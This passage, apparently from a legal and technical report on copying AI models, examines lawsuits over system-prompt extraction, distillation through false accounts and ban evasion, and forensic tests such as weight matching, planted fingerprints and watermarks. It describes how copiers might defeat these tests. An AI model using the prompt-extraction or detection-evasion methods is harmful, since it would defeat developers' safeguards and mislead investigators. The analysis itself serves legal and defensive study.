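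Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had obtained nothing, that the prompt was still confidential and that its conduct was standard benchmarking (Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*). If Pathway had obtained nothing, OpenEvidence could not have won a claim that Pathway acquired or used a trade secret, but a court can also act against threatened misappropriation.

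OpenEvidence's own account of benchmarking would help a distiller. It accepted that competitors may properly test a model's ordinary outputs, and compared this to a soda maker buying a rival's drink to taste it. It compared asking for the system prompt to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. A distiller goes further than tasting, because it trains its own model on millions of outputs, but on this view those ordinary outputs are still not the recipe.

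OpenEvidence's three suits ended without a judgment on the trade-secret question. It dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, keeping the right to sue again, after its competitor Doximity bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Within days, it settled a similar suit against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Its suit against Doximity lasted another year before the companies settled (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

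The cases did not settle what counts as a reasonable measure to protect a model that the public can query. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) predicts that Massachusetts courts will keep looking for concrete contractual and technical limits. A company can keep a model's weights on a secure server, but the model has to process its system prompt whenever it answers a user.

OpenEvidence also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. A system prompt may count as a copyrighted work because a person writes it, but a reasoning trace probably doesn't because a model generates it. The law would therefore probably be of little use to OpenAI.

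### Terms of service and licences

OpenAI's terms, as quoted by Beck Reed Riden, forbid using its models' answers to develop "imitation frontier AI models". Read literally, that wording would not cover a small tool such as a PDF converter.

An account holder who trains a competing model in violation of such a term is in breach of contract if the term is enforceable. A distiller that used a transfer station may never have accepted the terms. The provider would then have to sue the station for breach, or the distiller for inducing it.

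Even a provider that won might not recover much. Contract damages compensate the provider for its loss, and courts require reasonably certain proof of the amount. Larkmoor was paid for every answer, so it would have to show which customers it later lost to the student model rather than to another competitor. Courts do not normally award punitive damages for breach of contract.

Larkmoor could try to avoid the problem by fixing the damages for a breach in its terms. The social network X did this in 2024, setting $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day. But courts refuse to enforce a sum that is a penalty rather than a fair estimate of the loss.

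Federal copyright law may also override contract terms, because contracts fall under state law and copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Judges disagree about when a contract creates such rights. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a phone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online, although the licence forbade commercial use. Copyright did not protect the listings, but a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it.

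A federal appeals court in New York took a narrower view in 2022. Genius, a song lyrics website, accused Google of breaching its terms by displaying lyrics copied from its pages. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court decided that its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X's complaint against a company that collected and sold public posts, partly because X was trying to control material that belonged to its users.

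The last two cases are awkward for AI companies that disclaim ownership of their models' answers. The companies could reply that customers are free to copy the answers and have only promised not to train competing models on them, a restriction on use that has no equivalent in copyright. That argument would probably succeed in Chicago, but its success is much less certain in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

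Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less likely to enforce clauses against competition than clauses against harmful uses. California law voids many contracts that stop people from doing business, although the state's Supreme Court decided in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that restrictions between companies can be valid if they are reasonable. A ban on using one supplier's answers seems milder than a ban on competing, since the customer can still build a rival model from other data.

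Licences for open-weight models are harder to enforce if nobody owns the copyright in the weights. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source software licence may infringe copyright, which makes it easier for the author to get a court order. Without a copyright, Moonshot can enforce Kimi K3's revenue threshold, and Meta its naming rule, only as contract terms. Meta makes people accept its licence before a download, which helps to prove a contract, but a person who gets the same file from a third party's page may not have agreed to the licence.

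If Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 without permission or credit, Moonshot would have had to put a value on the missing credit. Trademark law would not have helped much either, because in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) the Supreme Court refused to treat a seller's failure to credit the original creator as a false statement of a product's origin. Trademark law does help against a transfer station that advertises Claude but supplies a cheaper model, because the station uses Anthropic's name to mislead customers.

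### Breaking terms and evading a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and victims can also sue under it. The Supreme Court limited its reach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), overturning the conviction of a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The sergeant had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. The majority held that someone who may enter a part of a system does not violate the Act by entering it for a bad reason.

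A start-up that distils Lark through an account in its own name is in the same position as the sergeant, but banning it ends its permission to use Lark. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power, which combined people's social-media accounts, collected data from Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, and Power switched to new ones. The federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking Facebook's terms was not enough for liability, but that Power acted without authorisation once it carried on after the letter. Moonshot's and MiniMax's staff would be in much the same position if, as Anthropic says, new accounts replaced the ones it banned.

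The law on false identities is less clear when the user has not been banned. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to pass the identity check on a public state website and extract protected records. Someone who opens a Claude account under an invented name gets answers that any accepted customer could get, not another person's records. Anthropic could reply that it does not accept customers from China at all, so a user there who gave a false location got through a closed gate. No court appears to have decided whether a restriction by country counts as a gate or only as a contract term.

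An outsider who breaks into Larkmoor's servers to steal weights plainly violates the Act. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights may not violate it by stealing them, because the engineer had permission to open the file, although trade-secret law covers the theft. Pruning a file that someone already has involves no access to the owner's computers.

The Act applies more readily to resellers of access than to distillers. A transfer station that keeps replacing banned accounts does what Power did, and one that pays with stolen cards also commits ordinary fraud. A developer that buys transcripts from a station never accesses Anthropic's computers, and neither does someone who downloads a collection of Claude's answers from a public site.

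A victim usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year to sue. The cost of investigating counts toward that loss, so Anthropic would easily pass the threshold after tracing 24,000 accounts, though its award might be small.

### Patents

A patent would apply even to a copier who had signed no contract and taken no trade secret. Someone who prunes a model with a patented method infringes the patent even if they own the model. But new training and pruning methods are largely mathematical, and American courts reject patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patent cases rejected patents that only applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data.

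### Why owners have not sued over distillation

As of early December 2026, no model owner appears to have sued anyone over distillation. The most recent big accusation, OpenAI's against Moonshot on 30 September, does not seem to have led to a suit either (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

A developer that sues over distillation would have to prove that the defendant used its model's answers for training and not just for testing. A Chinese defendant might ignore the judgment, and an American one might demand to see what the developer had trained its own models on. Losing could be worse than not suing, because a ruling that training on the answers is lawful would apply to every customer. Developers can close accounts without going to court, and the government has been willing to act on their accusations.

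The table assumes that the copier had no permission. "Settled" means that courts or Congress have decided the point, usually for products other than AI models, and "untested" means that no court has decided it.

| Right | Resold | Pruned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Settled for loading code that people wrote, which a reseller needs a licence to copy. Untested for weights. | Untested. The file infringes only if weights have a human author. | Settled that a work needs a human author, which leaves the provider little or no claim to ordinary answers. |
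| Trade secrets | Settled that selling a stolen secret is unlawful, and that information its owner has published is no longer secret. | Settled that modifying a stolen secret is no excuse. Untested how much retraining would change that. | Untested. The claim is weak for ordinary answers and stronger for hidden reasoning. |
| Contract | Untested for open-weight licences. A reseller of access who accepted the terms can be sued for breaking them, but probably for a small sum. | Untested for open-weight licences, especially against someone who never accepted them. | Untested whether copyright law overrides a ban on training competing models. |
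| Computer fraud | Settled that breaking in for the weights is a crime. Reselling access after a ban is probably unlawful. | Settled that the Act concerns access, so pruning a file one already has is outside it. | Settled that breaking terms is generally not enough. Evading a ban is probably unlawful. False names without a ban are untested. |
| Patents | Settled that only a valid patent on something in the model or its use would matter. | Settled that using a validly patented pruning method infringes. | Untested. The leading developers have made no such claim. |

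## Which copies are unlawful in China, Europe and elsewhere

In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against a company that had copied the weights of a rival's model and used them in its own app. The court protected the model under unfair-competition law, not copyright.

### The comic-face case

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, introduced an effect that turned a user's face into a comic character in live video. Douyin's operator had trained the model behind it on hand-drawn characters paired with data from real people, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. On 4 August the company Yiruike added a very similar effect to its camera app, B612. Douyin's operator sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, seeking more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

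The Beijing High Court's account of the case appears in *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection published by a Communist Party office in the city (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室). Technical experts compared the two apps' pictures and models. The comic faces shared a style, small details and flaws. The models closely matched in structure, in the data of their convolutional layers (which pass small grids of weights across an image) and in other technical features. The layer data matter most because two teams might choose the same structure but would be very unlikely to arrive at the same weights by separate training.

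Yiruike said that an outside firm had developed its effect independently, but it produced no adequate records of the development, training data or tuning. Yiruike also had the opportunity to copy Douyin's effect. The judges concluded that it had very probably used Douyin's model directly. The trial court awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and dismissed the Douyin operator's other claims. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld that judgment on 31 March 2025.

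Both courts relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. The appeal judges reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained users and income from it. Yiruike had avoided the cost of data and training, then competed for the same users, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. The same publication reports that the appeal court ruled that copyright law did not protect the model. One likely reason is that Chinese law, like American law, requires a human creator.

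The Supreme People's Court included the case in its 2025 list of typical unfair-competition cases, which it publishes to make lower courts' decisions more consistent. The listed cases don't bind those courts as an American precedent would.

### Resold, pruned and distilled copies in China

A firm that resold Lark's stolen weights in China would be doing much the same as Yiruike did. Larkmoor could also sue for theft of trade secrets, which Chinese courts have made easier to prove. 吴 and 郑 (2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, describe a case about software that recognises where a fingertip is pointing. One company spent 17 months developing it. Its technology chief then left, founded another company, and was supplying a similar function in under two months. The Supreme People's Court treated that speed as suspicious. Because the new company also had access to the secrets and its product worked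 in much the same way, the court required it to prove independent development, and it lost because it could not. Chambers notes that the comparison of functions took the place of source code that the plaintiff could not obtain.

Pruning would change the structure and many of the weights, so a pruned copy of Lark might not match it as closely as Yiruike's model matched Douyin's. The reasoning in the Douyin case would still apply, since the pruner would also avoid the cost of training. A pruner who retrained heavily could point to its own investment, but the case sets no threshold for how much would be enough.

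Chinese law may also protect open-weight developers better than American law does. One company published 200 hours of recorded speech under an open licence that limited its use, and a competitor offered the recordings on its own website to attract registrations. The appeal court held that publishing the recordings had ended any trade secret, and that the collection wasn't original enough for copyright. It still found that the competitor had competed unfairly, partly because it had ignored the licence, and upheld damages of 100,000 yuan. By the same reasoning, Moonshot could sue a Chinese competitor that pruned Kimi K3 and sold it in breach of its licence, even if nobody owns copyright in the weights.

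Distillation is harder to bring under the Douyin ruling, because the student model has its own weights, whereas Yiruike lost for using Douyin's. An owner could argue that a distiller also saves the cost of research and takes the same customers. But in its account of the case, the High Court warns against applying the general clause too broadly, and says that similarity resulting from public research or lawful improvement should remain legal. The Supreme People's Court repeated the call for caution in September 2026, according to 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026).

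The 2025 revision of the law gives owners a more specific rule. Article 13 now forbids a business to use improper means, such as getting round technical measures, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds (汉坤 (2026)). The article also lists fraud, which describes false accounts and evaded bans well. It is less clear whether Anthropic "holds" Claude's answers as data, since each one is generated only when a customer asks for it. Hidden reasoning, which the provider does not release, is more likely to qualify.

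Chinese courts have protected collections of material that the claimant did not create. In a case from the same Beijing collection, a media company had to pay 5 million yuan for copying more than 50,000 short videos from a rival app, although the app's users had made many of them. An American judge, by contrast, dismissed X's claim over its users' posts. The lack of copyright in a model's answers might therefore matter less in a Chinese court than in an American one.

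Chinese courts may also be able to demand the evidence that American owners lack. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes (最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026)). 安 (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* that a developer who denies infringement must produce its training-data sources and training records. If courts apply this to unfair-competition claims, a developer accused of distillation would have to produce its records or risk losing. The guidance does not settle whether copyright can protect AI output. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023, but gave it to the user who had written the prompts, which would not help a model provider.

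### The European Union

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 covers stolen weights in much the same way as American law. It also covers "infringing goods", which include goods whose characteristics, functioning or production process benefit significantly from an unlawfully taken secret. A pruned copy of Lark would clearly benefit. So would a new model that the thief trained in its own data centre on Lark's output probabilities, even though that model would contain none of Lark's weights. It is less clear whether a model offered only as an online service counts as "goods".

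The directive lets people learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty limits them. A start-up that distilled Lark through its own account could rely on this, but Larkmoor would reply that its terms impose such a duty. The start-up has a second defence, which is that Lark's ordinary answers are hardly secret. A distiller using false accounts would lose the first defence but keep the second.

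Copyright gives model owners little protection. The EU's Court of Justice has held that copyright protects a work only if it reflects its author's free and creative choices, and in *Football Dataco v Yahoo* (2012) it held that labour and skill are not enough. Larkmoor's $500 million is therefore irrelevant. Its engineers chose the architecture and data, but mostly for technical reasons, and they did not choose any individual weight. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) the same court held that copyright does not cover what a program does, so a student model does not infringe by doing what Lark does.

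The EU also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and protects investment rather than creativity. Model weights probably do not qualify, even when the file holds a trillion numbers and was very expensive to produce. A database is a collection of independent items that people can consult individually, and each item must keep some informative value when taken out. A departure time from a railway timetable is still useful on its own, whereas a single weight of 0.0137 from Lark means nothing without the others.

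Even if weights met the definition of a database, the database right probably wouldn't protect them. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that the right protects investment in finding, checking or presenting existing data, not in creating it, and training creates the weights. The right also belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so Mistral could claim it but an American developer generally could not. Larkmoor's training set is more likely to qualify as a database than its model, which would matter if a thief took both.

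Contracts may protect AI providers better in Europe than in California. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) the Court of Justice held that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right may still restrict its use by contract. An AI provider could argue that a ban on training with its answers is enforceable for the same reason.

Rules on unfair competition between businesses are mostly national. Germany's come closest to covering the complaint against the Chinese developers. They forbid a business to offer an imitation of a competitor's product if it dishonestly obtained the knowledge needed to make it. A distiller that used 24,000 false accounts would meet the dishonesty condition. The original model's owner would still have to persuade a court that a student model with different weights is an imitation, and that the original has distinctive features to imitate.

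### Britain, Japan and South Korea

The United Kingdom has an unusual rule that could give owners copyright in model weights. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author lasts 50 years and belongs to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Larkmoor arranged Lark's training, so it could claim copyright in the weights. If it won, anyone who copied, pruned or resold them without permission would infringe, even after publication. Larkmoor would first have to show that the weights are an original literary work. Originality seems hard to show, because the work must reflect its author's creative choices and the weights would have no author.

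Larkmoor might also claim rights in the answers. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma* (2006), an English judge decided that the maker of an arcade pool game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the pictures on the screen. But a person who writes a long prompt contributes far more than a player moving a cue, and AI providers often assign their rights in answers to customers. The government consulted in 2024 on abolishing the rule.

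English courts are also considering whether a model's weights infringe copyright in its training data. In November 2025 the High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs, so the model was not an infringing copy. ITBear's *Getty诉Stability AI版权案二审焦点在模型权重* (2026) reports that Getty's appeal centres on the weights. In the same month as the High Court ruling, a Munich court reached a different conclusion about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. A reseller of stolen weights therefore faces a greater legal risk from authors in Germany than in England, at least until the appeal ends.

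Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects large bodies of data that a business supplies to selected customers under electronic controls. Since 2019 it has been unlawful to obtain such data by theft or fraud. This would help a developer that cannot easily call its weights secret because it delivers them to paying licensees, but the rule excludes data identical to what the public can get free, such as openly published weights. Japan's economy ministry treated distillation as a matter for the parties to settle by contract, and its 2018 template contract for AI development included a clause against training a new model on the original's inputs and outputs.

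South Korea has a similar rule on data and, since 2014, a general clause like China's. The clause bars a business from using the results of another's substantial investment or effort in ways contrary to fair commercial practice. In 2020 the Korean Supreme Court applied it in favour of golf-course owners whose courses a simulator company had reproduced. A student model also reproduces what someone else paid to develop, but no Korean court appears to have considered a case about one.

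The table gives the likely result where the copier had no permission. Courts have not tested most of these combinations on a large language model.

| Place | Selling stolen closed weights | Pruning and selling published weights in breach of the licence | Distilling through false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Unlawful | Probably unfair competition | Possibly unlawful under the 2025 data rule |
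| European Union | Unlawful | Breach of contract, if the copier accepted the licence | Weak claim, except perhaps under national rules such as Germany's |
| United Kingdom | Unlawful | Breach of contract, or copyright infringement if the 1988 rule covers weights | Breach of contract, with a doubtful copyright claim to the answers |
| Japan | Unlawful | Breach of contract | Uncertain, because the data rule may not cover answers |
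| South Korea | Unlawful | Possibly unfair competition | Possibly unfair competition |

### Suing a copier abroad

A court can usually hear a case against a company based in its country, and often one against a foreign company that causes harm there. But its judgment has direct force only in that country, so to collect money elsewhere, the winner has to ask a local court to enforce the judgment.

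English and American courts reached conflicting results in the SAS dispute, whose facts resemble distillation. World Programming, a British company, licensed SAS's statistical software, studied how it behaved and wrote a competing program that did the same work. World Programming won in England, but in North Carolina SAS won about $79 million for breach of its licence and fraud, after the court tripled the damages. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to enforce that judgment, partly because European software law overrides licence terms that forbid such study, and partly because a British statute bars the enforcement of multiplied damages. American courts then stopped World Programming from licensing its program to new customers in the United States until it paid.

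The rules that China's Supreme People's Court set out in 2021 for recognising foreign civil judgments do not cover intellectual property or unfair competition. An international convention on judgments, which applies in the EU and the United Kingdom, also excludes intellectual property. If Anthropic won a judgment against Moonshot in San Francisco, it could therefore collect little beyond what Moonshot owns or earns in the United States.

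Anthropic could sue in China instead. In one case on the Supreme People's Court's 2025 list, a New Zealand company won 1.8 million yuan from a former employee and a Wuhan firm for taking its method of purifying a protein. But an insider taking a production process is much more clearly unlawful than distillation. Anthropic would also have to explain what business it had lost in a market it refuses to serve, to judges whose government calls distillation a neutral technique.

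The American company AMSC sought redress in both China and the United States after an employee of its Austrian subsidiary sold code for controlling wind turbines to AMSC's largest customer, China's Sinovel. AMSC began suing in China in 2011, and the cases were still unresolved when an American jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. That July Sinovel agreed to pay $57.5 million. American prosecutors had put AMSC's loss at more than $800 million.

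A contract may be easier to enforce abroad than a property right. China, the United States and most other countries belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. If Larkmoor's terms sent disputes to arbitration, Larkmoor could ask a Chinese court to enforce an award for breach without needing it to recognise an American judgment. Larkmoor would have to show that the distiller, and not just a transfer station or an invented customer, had agreed to the terms.

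Courts have more power over sales in their own country. A German judge who found that a model significantly benefited from Lark's stolen weights could forbid its sale in Germany, even if a Chinese court disagreed. The threat of a ban matters to a company selling subscriptions to German businesses, but much less to one that has published the weights. A German court can order a website to remove the file, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

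## How an owner can prove a model was copied

Yiruike lost its case in Beijing partly because experts could compare its model with Douyin's. Most owners start with less evidence, because a rival that sells answers through an API does not show them its weights. A distilled copy's weights would not match the owner's anyway.

To tell whether a model was copied, researchers look for watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a hidden signal that the owner deliberately puts into a model or its outputs. A fingerprint is any trait that identifies a model or its descendants, whether it arose during training or the owner planted it. Either is weak evidence if unrelated models often show it too, so testers need to know how many unrelated models a test flags as well as how many copies it detects.

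### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning a model changes each weight only slightly, whereas two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they learn much the same things. A tester who has both files can compare matching tables of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exact proportion and usually close to 0 for large tables of unrelated weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a score of 0.998 for a compressed copy of Mistral 7B and the original, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

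Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model whose full file is about 15 gigabytes. It combines cosine similarity with three other measures and searches a database of possible parent models. They tested it on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent, and it correctly identified all 13. It also raised no false alarms on 107 pairs of models from different families. But that test is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 3%, which could produce many false matches on a model-sharing site like Hugging Face, which hosts about 2.9 million models. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst possible error, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is inconclusive.

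Merging models leaves detectable traces because it averages the parents' weights. Monarch-7B's developer published its recipe, a mix of three parents in shares of 36%, 34% and 30%. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the shares from samples alone as 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Their method needs a list of candidate parents, though, and it gives misleading shares if the true parent is missing from it.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely two models are to match by chance in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because any unit could have learned any function in training. The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 still pairs with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2. In unrelated models, the pairings are in random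 order. If a layer had four units, all four would line up by chance once in 24 tries on average. A layer of Meta's Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, so a close alignment by chance is practically impossible.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models in 210 pairs, of which 69 were related. Their unit-matching tests found that the similarity in every related pair was extremely unlikely to have arisen by chance. An owner could therefore require odds of a million to one before accusing anyone and still catch all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and trained on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number Meta had used to train Llama 2 itself. The method also linked Miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B, so the leaked model was itself derived from another.

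The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests did not link them. This matters to an accused developer because shared training data alone does not trigger an accusation.

### Disguised and pruned weights

A copier can defeat the simplest tests by shuffling the units in each layer, which changes the file but not the model's answers. HuRef, a method from 2023, multiplies certain tables of weights together so that the shuffling cancels out, as *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Zhu and colleagues found other ways to disguise a copy that HuRef failed to detect.

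The researchers' own tougher test relies on the fact that each unit has two sets of incoming weights, which a copier apparently has to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. To imitate a determined copier, the researchers took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and replaced one layer's units with new ones trained from scratch. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test still linked the altered model to Llama 2 every time. This test no longer gives exact probabilities, although its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread out much as chance would predict.

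The same test works on pruned models. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test matched each layer of the smaller model to the layer it came from in the larger one. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot yet do this because it stops the comparison when the models have different numbers of layers. An owner who did the pruning could also look for a mark hidden in the pattern of deletions, such as the QR codes used by Chen and colleagues.

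In *REEF* (2024), a tester gives the original and suspect models the same sentences and records each model's list of internal numbers at the end of each sentence. The two models' lists may differ in length, so the software compares how similar each model's lists are to one another. If one model gives sentences 1 and 2 similar lists and sentence 3 a very different one, a derived model should do the same. According to *ImF* (2025), this method still works after fine-tuning, pruning, merging and shuffling.

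REEF is less reliable at choosing between close relatives. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 models, using 200 sentences and a list of candidate parents that included other members of the same families. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 models and among the top three for 21. That would help an investigator draw up a shortlist, but relying on the top candidate alone would have identified the wrong parent in seven cases.

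None of these methods detects distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a student model and its teacher as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can reveal distillation.

### Testing a model through its answers

If the weights of a suspected copy are private, the owner can only test it by asking it questions. The owner can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before releasing the original model, which means fine-tuning it to give a secret answer to a secret question. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example question that begins "slight tennis blame based exposure therapist". The planted answer is another string of random words, which no unrelated model would plausibly produce.

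If the owner's test questions are ones no ordinary customer would type, a reseller could block them. The owner can plant ordinary-looking questions instead, but *ImF* points out that answers unrelated to the questions still look unnatural. More natural answers are easier to hide, but an unrelated model is also more likely to give one by chance. The owner then needs to use several questions and calculate how likely an unrelated model is to match the answers by chance.

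Suppose Larkmoor planted ten questions in Lark, and an unrelated model gives each secret answer with probability 1%. The probability of exactly three matches is 120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷, or about 0.000112, where 120 is the number of ways to choose three questions from ten. Including four or more matches raises the probability to about 0.000114, or about one unrelated model in 9,000. Larkmoor could therefore reasonably suspect that a model with three matches was copied, even if the copier's fine-tuning had erased the other seven.

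The calculation assumes that the matches are independent. If all ten answers come from one obscure web page, an unrelated model may give all ten if it learned the page and none if it didn't. If 1% of unrelated models learned the page, the test would flag one innocent model in 100. The assumed 1% chance that an unrelated model matches any one answer should also be checked against real unrelated models. If the true chance is 10%, an unrelated model will match three or more answers about 7% of the time.

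The result is even weaker evidence if Larkmoor chose the questions after seeing the suspect's answers. If Larkmoor asked 1,000 questions, an unrelated model would match about ten by chance, and reporting only those ten would make it look like a perfect match. Searching many suspects causes a similar problem. If Larkmoor tried its ten questions on every model on Hugging Face, it would expect more than 300 false matches.

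Fine-tuning can weaken planted answers, and merging the model with another can dilute them, since the other model never learned them. Pruning may delete the parts of the model that produce them. A distilled student would learn them only if the distiller happened to ask the secret questions.

Owners who planted no identifying mark in their model have to rely on its ordinary behaviour. Comparing answers directly is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that the next-token probabilities of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed from Llama 2's more than those of two independently trained models did. Fine-tuning had changed CodeLlama's answers enough to hide its ancestry in this comparison.

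*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses control models, which are unrelated to the suspected parent, to judge whether a suspect was derived from it. If the suspect gives the same next word as its suspected parent, Lark, on 62% of prompts, but the controls agree with the suspect on 58% to 61%, the 62% may mean very little. The method tests whether the agreement with Lark exceeds that of the best control by more than chance would explain. In tests on more than 600 models, it found 80–90% of the derived ones, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. Real accusations could be right less often, because copies may be rarer among real suspects than in the tests.

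*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that gives exact probabilities without requiring the owner to plant anything. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise text seen late in training better than text seen early. If Larkmoor shuffled Lark's training documents at random, an independent model's memorisation of them should be unrelated to their order in Lark's training. Larkmoor could estimate how well the suspect model has memorised passages from many documents, then check whether memorisation is stronger for documents later in Lark's sequence, as it would be in a copy.

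This test requires either a great deal of text from the suspect or retraining several models. Larkmoor would also have to reveal some of its training order for anyone else to check the result, and many developers don't want to say what they trained on. The paper suggests disclosing only the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Finding traces of a teacher

A distilled model resembles the model it started from as well as its teacher. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the first tokens of models' answers to the same prompts. The models included the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. The R1-trained Qwen 7B and 14B models matched DeepSeek-V3's first token on 85% of prompts. But two of Alibaba's own Qwen3 models matched it on 86%, and InternLM, another Chinese model, on 85%.

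Agreement of 85% doesn't prove distillation, because the same test would implicate InternLM, whose agreement is more likely due to similar training data. The comparison is more informative if the tester knows which model the student started from. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of prompts, and the version trained on R1's answers agreed on 79%, so the training probably made it more like DeepSeek. But a competitor with a closed model is unlikely to tell the owner which model it started from.

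An owner can prepare better evidence by watermarking the model's answers. In one common method, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into green and red halves at each step. The owner's software then makes green tokens slightly more likely. An ordinary text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones, and the chance of it containing 130 or more is about 1 in 70,000.

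In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta showed that this signal can survive distillation. A student trained on watermarked answers picks up a faint preference for green tokens, because the same preceding words always make the same tokens green. They called such text radioactive. When they could examine the student's weights, they detected the watermark with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false positive, even if only 5% of the training text had carried it.

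The preference for green tokens may be far too weak to notice in one answer. Suppose it raises the green share from 50% to 52%. A 200-token answer would then have about 104 green tokens, which an unrelated model could easily produce by chance. A 10,000-token sample would have about 5,200, which an unrelated model would reach about once in 30,000 tries. The tester should count each repeated phrase only once, because repeats add no new evidence.

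A distiller can weaken the watermark by mixing the answers with plenty of other data or by having another model rewrite them. The method also works only on answers that the provider watermarked before selling them. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini app since 2024. A watermark of this kind doesn't help against someone who has stolen the weights, because the provider's software adds it as the model writes, and the thief can run the model without that software.

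### Access logs and mistaken names

Access logs like Anthropic's can show who collected a model's answers but not whether they trained on them. An owner could test whether they did by randomly choosing which answers to send. Suppose Larkmoor writes two equally good answers to each of 1,000 questions from a suspicious account, sends one at random and keeps the other. Later it finds that the rival's model gives the sent answer a higher probability than the unsent one in 560 pairs. A model that had never trained on the answers would do so in about half the pairs, and would reach 560 or more only about once in 12,000 tries.

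The rival's other training data cannot explain the result, because Larkmoor chose the answers at random. This test gives much stronger evidence than a similarity in writing style, but it requires access to the probabilities from the rival's model, and heavy rewriting of the answers before training could hide the effect.

Screenshots in which one company's model introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude are much weaker evidence, although they attract the most attention online. The web now contains so many conversations with those chatbots that any model trained on web pages may learn "I am ChatGPT" as a common reply to "Who are you?" Distillation produces the same mistake, so a screenshot can raise suspicion but cannot show whether the developer collected answers through false accounts or failed to filter its web data.

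A model that gives its correct name may still be a copy, because a few hundred training examples are enough to change the name it gives. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used two signs of distillation: contradictions in what models say about their own identity, and similar answers. Models with no teacher in common could show both signs, so they are more useful for studying how alike models have become than for accusing a particular developer.

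### False claims by accusers

Most of these tests assume that the accuser is honest. In 2024 Jian Liu and colleagues showed how a dishonest accuser could win against an innocent developer. They worked mainly with image-recognition models, for which owners had proposed fingerprints made of specially chosen images. A copy would give those images the same unusual labels as the owner's model, and unrelated models supposedly would not.

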